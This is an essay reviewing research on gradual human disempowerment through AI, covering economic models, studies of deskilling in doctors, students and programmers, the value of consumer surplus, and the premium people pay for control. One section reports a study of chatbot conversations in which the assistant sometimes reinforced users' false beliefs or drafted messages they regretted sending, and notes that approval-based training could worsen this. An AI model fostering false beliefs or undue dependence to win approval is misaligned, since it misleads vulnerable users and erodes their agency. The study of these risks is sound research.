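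The hypothesis therefore combines two claims. One is that most people lose power to the few who own the machines. The other is that even the owners lose power, because they rely on AI to run their companies and fall behind competitors when they interfere. Evidence for the first claim isn't evidence for the second. If only the first were true, a small group of shareholders would rule, so people would still be in charge.

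*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) examines the first claim with an economic model. Automation raises the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and the resulting inequality makes a successful workers' revolt more likely. A state that represents the owners can respond by limiting automation, redistributing money or repressing political action. Repression and automation reinforce each other. Repression makes further automation safer for the owners, and they have more reason to repress as capital accumulates and automation spreads. The state prefers repression unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or there is very little capital. This result holds even if firms can create new kinds of work for people. In a democracy, the owners become more willing to back a coup as capital accumulates.

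This is a theoretical result, and it assumes a state or a class of owners that acts in its own interest. Voters might act first. In the LessWrong post *Inequality <> Democracy <> ASI*, frmsaul (2026) argues that voters put up with inequality because they believe it produces growth, and that they will vote against it once AI does all the work and allocates all the capital, because inequality will then no longer add to growth. This is a reasonable prediction about what voters would want, but they can act on it only if elections still decide who governs, and in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues the owners have a motive to end such elections.

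Oil states offer a rough historical comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent heavily on health care, schooling and public-sector jobs for their citizens but have given them little say in government. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

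The comparison therefore only partly supports Kulveit and colleagues. A government that doesn't depend on its people's work may still provide for them, so people can be well off but have little agency. Strong democratic institutions can also survive a large income from oil, at least if they were in place before it. This gives some support to the paper's proposal to tax tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process, before governments lose their reason to care about workers. But no oil state has ever been able to function without human officials, police and soldiers, so even Norway is an incomplete test.

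### Whether societies correct course

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the most direct criticism of both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, arguing that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In reality, Jedlička argues, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

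Opposition lowers *r* in the earlier sum. If losing jobs to software leads people to organise, an economic loss may produce a political gain. The Dutch groups that persuaded a court to end the SyRI welfare-fraud system are a small example. Predictions of disempowerment could even help to prevent it if people believe them.

Jedlička is right that leaving out conflict makes a smooth loss of human agency look more likely than it is. But including conflict doesn't guarantee that people win. Conflict is central to the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which the threat of revolt leads to repression. Jedlička doesn't predict a good outcome either, and expects that the approach of very advanced AI may cause major social upheaval before the technology arrives.

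Opposition also depends on what people can withhold. Workers have often won concessions because a strike stopped production, but people without jobs can't stop production by striking. They can still vote, sue, protest and refuse to buy. The case for correction is therefore strongest while institutions still need people, and weakens as automation proceeds. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) raises a similar worry, that AI could concentrate global power enough to undermine vital political institutions unless people take care to reinforce their local foundations. Tocqueville also recommended local bodies, but mainly because they give citizens practice in managing things together.

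### How fast organisations change

Adoption may be too slow for any of this to happen soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the adoption of AI lags decades behind its invention in work where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity took about 40 years to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it.

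AI capabilities have advanced quickly since then, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect that to continue. They call advanced AI transformative but think its effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by its capabilities. Like Jedlička, they object to technological determinism, which they find among both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. If they are right about this gap, companies and governments may need human judgement for longer than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

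The experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues complicates that last point. Participants deferred to the agent on questions with no checkable answer, even though the direction in which it leaned was random. People can therefore hand over judgement before AI is any better at it than they are. The speed of adoption also depends on who has to change. A hospital needs approval, training and new procedures before it automates triage, whereas Teresa subscribed to her evening companion in a few minutes. Her personal life may therefore change years before the institutions she deals with.

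Slow adoption can alter the outcome, though it doesn't refute a hypothesis about gradual change. Suppose one round of automation reduces people's influence by 10 points, and laws, courts and elections can restore 3 points a year. If the round takes a year, people lose 10 points and recover at most 3. If it takes five years, they lose 2 points a year, which the institutions can fully restore.

This works only if the institutions can still restore 3 points in the fifth year. Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as an important source of stability but say that they need serious reform, and they want society's resilience to become central to managing AI risks. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the ability to correct mistakes will decline, because it depends on officials, journalists and voters who still know how to do the work that software has taken over.

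## Evidence on lost skill and lost control

People can take work back from software only if they still know how to do it. Researchers have tested doctors, students and programmers to see whether using AI makes them worse at working without it. People cite the results to support three different claims. *Decline* means that using AI for a task makes someone worse at doing it alone. *Lasting loss* means that she is still worse after a period without the AI. *Spread* means that relying on AI for some decisions weakens her judgement about others. A commuter who depends on spoken directions would show decline and lasting loss, but not spread, if he still got lost after a month without his phone but chose a pension as sensibly as ever.

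For skill, the cumulative argument depends mostly on whether the damage from each system spreads beyond the skill it replaces. If each of Teresa's ten systems damages only that one skill, she loses up to ten skills, and ten separate assessments could in principle count them all. But if each system also makes her a little worse at reading a contract or questioning an official, separate assessments will miss that damage, because each tests her only on the task its system took over.

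### Doctors who work without AI after using it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares doctors' unassisted examinations before and after they began using such software regularly. Nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

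The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after statistical adjustment, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* understates the fall by calling it a 6% drop, since six points is about a fifth of the starting rate. The result surprised the researchers, who told The Hospitalist that every participant had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

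However, this before-and-after comparison was not randomised. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the heavier workload may explain some of the fall. The mix of patients may also have changed. If a smaller share of the later patients had adenomas, the doctors would have found them less often without having lost any skill.

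A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but their patients were somewhat different by then, and after adjustment for this they were no better or worse than at the start.

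Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the decline may be temporary. Another possible reason for the difference is that the experienced Norwegians paid the software little attention and kept practising all along, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

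Thirteen doctors are also too few to rule out a modest decline. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better, and one of the less experienced doctors did only 14 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI also did not decline, but doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

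### Students and programmers who learn with AI

Students may never acquire a skill in the first place, which is a different loss from that of the doctors, who already had the skill that the researchers tested. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise mathematics with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. Pupils with the chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those with books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam taken without help, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group with books, while the tutor group scored about the same.

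Bastani and colleagues conclude that the pupils learned less mainly because they used the chatbot as a crutch. The chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, but its mistakes on a practice problem had little effect on the matching exam question, even though they sharply lowered marks on the practice problem itself. Pupils with the chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with the tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they had. This weakens the argument from consent, because people cannot weigh a loss that they don't notice. The exam came straight after the practice, though, and all the pupils attended one school.

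Adults who learn at work may have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. That half scored about four points lower out of 27 on a quiz taken afterwards without AI, a gap the researchers put at 17%. They also did not complete the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

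The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers who used AI typically ran into only one error during the tasks, compared with three for those without it, so they had less practice at fixing errors. People who supervise AI-written code need to be able to find its mistakes.

How the programmers used the assistant seemed to make a large difference. Groups that asked it for explanations, or only asked about concepts, averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, while groups that let it write or repair the code averaged between 24% and 39%. But each group had only two to seven members, and because they chose their own approach, the more curious or capable programmers may simply have asked better questions. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) also cites an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI,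 although participants who let the AI lead struggled to apply what they had learned to something new.

A larger set of experiments tested people who already had the basic skill (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*). The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had a chatbot that already had the answers. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

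In the first experiment, former chatbot users solved 57% of these problems and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers used a test without AI instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In the reading experiment, former chatbot users scored 76% and the others 89%. Former chatbot users also skipped more problems in all three experiments, although the difference in the second was small enough to be due to chance.

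Much of the gap probably reflects missed practice, because the participants without a chatbot had just practised on a dozen similar problems, while many of the others had copied answers. Ten minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to do fractions. The skipping suggests that some people were also less willing to make an effort once an easier way had been available. Liu and colleagues propose that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder and they turn to AI more readily next time. If so, reliance would reinforce itself, but the experiments were too short to show this.

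Surveys cover more people and longer periods, but they are weaker evidence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews several in which heavier users of AI scored lower on critical thinking or reported doing less of it. According to the review, surveys taken at a single point in time can't establish that anyone's skill declined. People who already think less critically may use AI more.

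### When AI improves learning

AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 274 people received hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no hints. Only the learners given ChatGPT's hints gained significantly more than those given none, but the gains from the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI mentoring, with rules against supplying answers, helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning.

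*GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education* found mixed results when it compared trainee teachers who prepared for class with AI to trainees who prepared by reading. The AI group ended with a better attitude to the course, but the reading group designed better lessons. Both groups managed their own study about equally well.

In these experiments AI tends to help learners when it makes them do the thinking, and to harm them when it does the thinking for them. This is encouraging for schools, which can choose their pupils' software, but less so for Teresa's son in the evenings. A chatbot that answers at once is just as easy for him to open as a tutor that makes him work, and he may well believe he learns as much from it.

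### How long the loss lasts

Most of this evidence concerns decline. The Turkish pupils, the programmers and Liu's participants all took their tests within minutes of using AI, so the results don't show whether they would have caught up in a week. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse later. The Norwegian trial is the most direct test of lasting loss in people who already had a skill, and it found none.

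It may matter whether a doctor has lost a skill or never acquired it. An experienced doctor who has become careless can recover by practising without the software, perhaps for only a few weeks, but a trainee who has always used it has no earlier level of skill to return to. The results for the less experienced Norwegians don't settle whether this difference matters, because each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

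Other effects can also outlast the tool. According to *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), experiments have found that people who work with a biased AI system can repeat its biases when they later judge alone. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a high-stakes workplace where early gains in efficiency hid a weakening of expert judgement that people noticed only later.

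### Control in everyday conversations

A person can keep all her skills and still let a machine run part of her life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, Claude's maker, and the other two helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment. The team used Claude models to rate each conversation so that nobody had to read users' messages.

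The models checked conversations for three dangers. The chatbot might leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by agreeing that her neighbours are spying on her. She might let it decide what is right or wrong, or whether her partner is a bad person. Or she might hand over personal decisions and actions, for instance by asking it what to write to someone she is dating and sending its words unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

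Milder cases were much more common in some areas of life than in others. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three. The figure was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. An average over all conversations therefore hides most of the problem, as averages over all jobs hid discrimination in the pymetrics hiring records.

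These figures describe risks, because transcripts seldom show what users did next. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had come to believe something false, and most of these users expressed no regret. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the chatbot had drafted. Some regretted it at once, and one typical comment was "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message have no particular reason to tell the chatbot. However, a language model produced the ratings. They were within one level of human raters' scores more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

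Measuring risk per conversation is also a form of separate assessment. If severe risks of false belief were spread randomly across conversations, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a 20% chance of at least one. They probably cluster among a small number of vulnerable people, so the share of users affected must be lower, but no one can calculate that share from conversations examined one at a time.

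Among conversations that users rated, those that put users at moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues note that this may reflect a real wish to defer to someone else. Even so, a company that trains its chatbot to win approval could unintentionally make the problem worse. The share of rated conversations that were risky also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although this might be due to a change in who gives feedback.

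The study provides little evidence about lost skill, because its definition of disempowerment leaves out most of it. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS counts as no less empowered, provided she can still see her situation accurately and act on her own values. Rates of disempowerment in this sense could therefore be low even if loss of skill were widespread.

### How much involvement workers want

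Some people want to hand over more work than they do now. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. For each of 844 computer-based tasks, workers in the relevant occupation rated how much they would like AI to do it, after considering whether they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job to automation. The average rating favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks. Workers strongly wanted automation for only about 7% of tasks and strongly resisted it for about 6%. The most common reason for wanting it was to free up time for more valuable work.

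The workers also placed each task on a five-point scale of human involvement, from AI doing everything to AI being unable to function without constant human input. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 45.2% of the occupations. But workers were rating how much collaboration would be needed to do the task well, which may be more or less than they wanted. For example, a worker may want to keep a task that she thinks AI could do alone. The answers are therefore a better guide to what workers thought AI could do in early 2025 than to how much control they want. Experiments in which people are asked to give up money for control come closer to measuring that.

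Shao and colleagues also asked workers about each task separately. A credit analyst may truthfully say of the data entry, the first draft of the report and the routine cases that she would be glad to hand each one over. She might still object to the job that remains if all three go, especially if the bank then needs half as many analysts. This is the same problem as in Kahn's railway example. Workers might have answered quite differently if they had been asked to choose between whole jobs with different mixtures of automated tasks.

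About 28% of participants expressed worry or another negative feeling when they described how they might use AI. Among them, 45% did not trust it to be accurate or capable enough, 23% feared for their jobs, and 16% thought it lacked human qualities. Distrust of AI's abilities should fade as it improves, but the other two worries may not.

### Whether reliance weakens other decisions

None of these studies directly tests whether the effects of relying on automation spread beyond the skill people stop practising. The doctors looked for growths before and after, the pupils sat an exam on the mathematics they had just practised, and Liu's participants worked on either fractions or reading throughout. A small change to Liu's design would provide a first test. Half the participants would solve fractions with a chatbot and half without, and then everyone would answer reading questions alone. If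 the chatbot group gave up sooner on the reading, the effect would have spread beyond fractions.

Losses in one area may carry over to others, because patience with a hard problem, the habit of checking an answer and confidence in one's own judgement are useful in almost every area of life. Someone who loses them while doing homework may also miss them when arguing with a landlord. Rismanchian, a researcher who discussed a working paper on students' use of AI with FutureEd, worried that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science. That worry is reasonable, but so far it is only a conjecture.

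There is also reason to doubt that handing over some tasks makes people worse at others. Psychologists have generally found that practising one skill does little for dissimilar ones. People who train their memory for digits, for example, don't become better at remembering faces. Neglecting one skill may therefore do little harm to others. People who hand over tedious decisions may also have more energy for the ones they still make.

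Longer studies of older technologies have produced mixed results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that habitual GPS use predicted worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. This is evidence of a lasting effect, but only on an ability closely related to navigation. The same paper describes an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This counts against the idea that relying on machines generally damages the mind, but it is weak evidence of a benefit, because people in cognitive decline often stop using computers. The result also may not apply to chatbots, because the analysis covered technology in general, and writing a letter on a computer requires more thought than asking a chatbot to write it.

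The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied are closer to Teresa's situation, because some users relied on Claude for nearly everything, including medical, legal and family matters, work and daily routine. In one summary, a user asked whether to shower or eat first. But each transcript covers a single conversation, so it can't show whether these people began by asking about one kind of decision and gradually lost confidence in making others. Many of them were in distress, and a personal crisis could make someone rely on a chatbot in every area at once.

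Decline therefore has good experimental support, at least when people let AI do the thinking while they learn. The evidence on lasting loss is thin and mixed. Spread has a plausible mechanism and some suggestive observations behind it, but no comparable test.

### A study that could settle the question

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the evidence is limited. Experiments can measure whether people acquire a skill, but only on a small scale. Companies' usage data cover millions of people but don't record what they can do alone. To find out whether loss of skill or control spreads, a study would have to follow the same people for years, vary how many areas of their lives they automate, and test them on decisions they haven't delegated.

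Researchers should randomly assign how much each participant automates. Comparing people who already automate a great deal with people who don't would not be enough, because illness, overwork or a crisis could lead someone to delegate more and also impair her judgement.

Suppose researchers choose nine areas, such as navigation, shopping, letter writing and household budgeting. They randomly assign volunteers to receive free software, and encouragement to use it, in none, three, six or all nine areas. They also pick the three or six areas at random, so that one unusually harmful app can't produce the whole result. All the volunteers keep certain decisions for themselves, such as where to live and how to settle a dispute.

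At the start, and once a year for five years, everyone takes tests without AI on tasks that none of the software handles. They might compare two tenancy agreements, look for the mistake in a letter about benefits, or judge whether a confident piece of advice is wrong. The researchers also record how long people try before giving up. At the end, the volunteers do without the software for a month and then take the tests again, which would help to distinguish a lasting loss from a temporary one.

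The table gives invented changes in the test score, in points, compared with people who automate nothing. Each column is a different possible result.

| Areas automated | No spread | Plain sum | Reinforcement | Threshold | Gain from freed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 6 | 0 | −6 | −4 | 0 | +2 |
| 9 | 0 | −9 | −9 | −9 | +3 |

The trial needs groups that automate only some of the nine areas. If it compared only people who automate nothing with people who automate all nine, it would find the same loss of nine points whether the effects added up, reinforced one another or appeared only past a threshold. If the result matched the first column, the cumulative argument would lose most of the support it draws from evidence on skill, although its other parts would be unaffected. If it matched the last column, people would be recovering agency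 elsewhere, as critics of the argument expect.

Keeping people to their assigned group would be hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and around a quarter still did in the next pilot, after a stricter warning. Over five years, many more would do so. The researchers should therefore compare people by what they were offered, as Bastani and colleagues did with their classes, and separately measure how much each person actually delegates. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes such a measure, based on how the thinking in a task is divided between the person and the AI tool.

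The trial would also have to be large. Liu's experiments found gaps of between 0.2 and 0.45 standard deviations on the same kind of problem, and an effect on unrelated decisions would presumably be smaller. Researchers need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. If the groups differ only half as much as planned in what they delegate, the effect also halves, and each group needs about 6,300 people. A trial with four groups would then need about 25,000 people, plus more to allow for dropouts. This would be expensive, but medical researchers have run trials of that size.

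Even this trial would cover only people who delegate by choice. Researchers could not ethically assign someone to lose her job or have software refuse her a loan. They might instead compare towns where benefits offices automate their decisions at different times, but this would be weaker evidence. A trial of volunteers also could not reproduce what happens when nearly everyone automates. The council would keep its coin machines and the energy supplier its telephone staff, because 25,000 people spread across a country are too few to make either withdraw the service. The trial could therefore measure damage to people's judgement, but not the loss of alternatives they might want to choose.

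## What cheaper goods give and what people pay to keep control

Even a perfect measure of lost skill would not show how much people mind losing it, or how large a saving would make up for the loss. Economists estimate, in money, what a cheaper or better product is worth to its buyers and what people will give up to keep making a decision themselves. The two kinds of estimate come from different methods and often concern different people.

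### What buyers gain

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have paid for something and what they did pay. Suppose a grocery delivery service costs €10 a month and has three customers, who would have paid up to €30, €20 and €12. Their surpluses are €20, €10 and €2, or €32 in all. If automation cuts the price to €6, each of them gains another €4. A fourth person, who would pay at most €8, now joins and gains €2. The total surplus rises to €46, even though total spending falls from €30 to €24.

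Researchers can value a free product by asking how much money people would want for doing without it, which economists call willingness to accept. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all tools like ChatGPT and Claude for a month in exchange for one sum, drawn at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the answers, the researchers estimated that the average user would have wanted $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying these averages by twelve months and the number of adult users gives an annual consumer surplus of $116 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026.

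Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the consumer surplus from AI at $97 billion for 2024, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026. The average user's valuation fell slightly between March and July, so the growth over those months came from new users.

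The averages depend on a minority who value the tools very highly. In March 2026, half of all users would have given up every chatbot for a month for $11.48, while 12% refused even $500. The researchers capped each valuation at $500, so the total may be too low. It may also be too high, because nobody had to give anything up and people often name larger sums when no real money is involved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the estimate leaves out wider effects such as addiction and the loss or gain of expertise.

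### Who keeps the savings

Chatbots are an unusual case because most users pay nothing. Collis and Brynjolfsson compared their estimate of $97 billion in consumer surplus for 2024 with about $7 billion in American revenue for four leading AI companies. On those figures, users received 93% of the combined sum, although revenue is not profit and the companies may charge more once they stop competing for users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate by William Nordhaus that innovators kept about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

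These figures concern the companies that create a technology. Teresa's energy supplier only uses one, and how much of the saving it passes on depends on its own market. Suppose automating the telephone line saves €5 per customer. If suppliers compete hard, the price should fall by about €5. A monopoly would cut the price by only €2.50 and keep the rest in the textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and each extra customer costs the same to serve.

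The historical evidence is mixed on whether automation's savings reach buyers. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied industrial robots in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and found that the robots raised productivity and lowered the prices of what industries produced, which is fairly direct evidence that buyers gained. But Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that American firms' prices had risen from an average of 21% above marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Other economists dispute the size of that increase, and automation is only one of its possible causes. Still, it is a reason not to assume that competition will lower prices by as much as costs fall.

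Software that shops for people could change the split again. In the economic model of *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), an AI shopping agent can raise or lower consumer surplus, depending partly on which products the platform carries. The platform and its customers can both be better off than without AI under one selection of products but not under another, where customers as a group may lose even though some of them find products that suit them better. Teresa's shopping app might therefore save her effort but not money.

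In several of the ten areas of Teresa's life, the main saving goes to somebody else. When the council automates its benefits checks, taxpayers save on staff, and Teresa avoids a trip and a queue. When employers automate their screening, they save on recruiters, and she can apply in minutes. Estimates of consumer surplus are much more informative about people who choose a product and use it themselves than about decision subjects, who may lose some control so that an organisation they never chose can cut its costs.

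### Lower prices as a gain in agency

When savings do reach people, they are worth most to those with the least money. Suppose Teresa has €50 a month left after rent, food and heating, and automation cuts her bills by €10. She now has 20% more to spend on everything else. A neighbour with €2,000 left over would gain only 0.5% from the same cut.

Saved time also tends to help poorer people more. A shop worker who spends a morning at the benefits office may lose a morning's pay, while a salaried manager can often slip out to deal with a form without losing any. Free advice from a chatbot likewise adds more to the options of someone who could never afford a lawyer than to those of someone who already has one. Anyone who proposes to slow automation for the sake of human agency has to count the loss of these gains in agency too.

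Money is a poor measure of such gains, because how much people will pay depends on how much money they have. A rich man might pay €100 to avoid an errand he barely minds, while Teresa could not afford that to avoid one that ruins her week. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income was only weakly related to how much people valued generative AI. If a poor user and a rich user both want $50 to give it up, that is a much larger part of the poor user's budget, so a total in dollars probably understates how much the tools matter to her.

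Income also distorts what people offer to pay for control. Teresa might offer only €2 to have a person rather than software review her benefits claim, because that is what she can spare. A comparison that adjusts her savings from cheaper goods for income should also adjust what she would pay to keep a say.

### What people pay to decide for themselves

The control premium is the expected money a person gives up to make a decision themselves. It is hard to measure because people also keep decisions when they expect to decide better than anyone else. Experimenters have tried several ways to remove this second motive.

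In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had each participant choose whether a payment would depend on her own answer to one quiz question or on a partner's answer to another. They had separately asked her how likely each answer was to be right. Based on these estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but the participants did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of her expected earnings to bet on herself.

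The prize was $20, so a participant who put her own chance at 50% and her partner's at 55% gave up an expected $1 by betting on herself. In their 2012 working paper, Owens and colleagues put the average premium at between $0.62 and $1.19 a choice. The lower figure assigns a premium of zero to anyone who didn't give up expected money to get or avoid control. On that count, 18 of 69 participants paid for control, six paid to avoid it and the rest did neither.

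*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment in which one person's decision also affected a partner. She could choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, or leave both choices to her partner. She stated the minimum effort her partner would have to make before she would hand over the decision. Her answer implied two gambles, one with control and one without, that she regarded as equally good. Later she valued the same two gambles as plain lotteries, which gave her no control in either case. On average, the gamble without control was worth about 17% more than the other, which is how much extra people had wanted to make up for losing the decision.

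*Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) used a simpler method with 1,422 people online. Each person first made ten choices between two lotteries, while the researchers adjusted the top prize of one until she seemed to like both equally. She then decided, at various prices, whether to pick one herself or let a stranger pick for her. Since she liked them equally, her only reason to pay was to make the choice herself. People paid an average of 5% of the lottery's expected value to do so.

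That average combines people who wanted opposite things. About 54% paid to choose and gave up an average of 14% of the expected value, 27% paid to have the stranger choose and gave up an average of 9%, and 19% would pay for neither. The median premium was below 1%. Each lottery was worth only about £1, but a repeat with 123 Swiss students and larger payments gave broadly similar results.

The 5% figure best isolates the value people place on choice for its own sake. The larger premiums may also include pride in one's own knowledge or a wish not to depend on a partner's effort. People may care about these things in real life too, so the 5% figure isn't necessarily the most relevant estimate.

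A practical decision can depend on which estimate of the value of control is used. Suppose Teresa spends €1,200 a year on electricity, and an app offers to choose her tariff and save her €100. She should accept if control is worth 5% of the amount at stake, or €60, but refuse if it is worth 15%, or €180. Nobody has shown that percentages from quizzes and lotteries apply to household bills, let alone to medical care or the choice of a school.

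### Handing decisions to software

People may object less when software decides for them than when another person does. Freundt and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which participants could leave the choice to a coin toss instead of a stranger. The average premium for keeping the choice fell by half, from 67 points to 33, on lotteries worth 1,350. Among the participants whose earlier choices had been most consistent, the premium was no longer clearly above zero. People therefore seem to pay partly for freedom from another person's will.

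Experiments suggest that people also prefer to keep control when they could delegate to AI. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) let participants hand over hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI agent or to a person. Participants kept too many decisions for themselves in both cases, even after learning that the agent performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. If this holds outside the laboratory, the control premium will slow automation less than studies of human delegates suggest.

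How people weigh control against other benefits also depends on the task. In three experiments, Schaap and colleagues (2025) offered 841 people human and algorithmic helpers for financial and romantic decisions. Both the benefits and how much control people kept affected which helper they accepted, but they weighed the two differently in finance and romance. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 tasks ranging from travel booking to emotional support. People wanted more automation when they expected it to save them money, and less when they feared it would make life less fulfilling.

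Many of them wanted AI to help with a task without taking it over. Among written answers from people open to at least a little automation, about two-thirds included a request for the AI to help, suggest or explain, and about half included a request for it to carry out the task (some included both). People explicitly kept approval or the final say for themselves in only 9% of the answers. Others may have assumed they would have it, so the low figure is weak evidence that they were willing to lose it.

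People also pay to choose who or what advises them. In an experiment on recommendation algorithms, Schleef (2026) found that people picked better options when the algorithm served only their interests than when it was biased. The amount they would pay for the unbiased algorithm varied widely. Someone who pays for a less biased algorithm gives up some control over individual choices but keeps control over how software makes those choices.

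### People who would pay to choose less

Some psychological research supports the people who paid a stranger to choose for them, though less than popular books suggest. In an experiment from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a jam-tasting table in a Californian grocery shop. Of the shoppers who stopped, 3% bought a jar when the table held 24 jams, and 30% did when it held six. Researchers called the effect choice overload, and it became a standard argument for offering people fewer options.

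Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants in 2010 and found an average effect close to zero, although results varied widely between experiments. To explain this variation, Alexander Chernev and colleagues argued in 2015 that extra options are more likely to put people off when the options are hard to compare or when people don't yet know what they want. These conditions would apply more to choosing an electricity tariff or a pension fund than to choosing a favourite breakfast.

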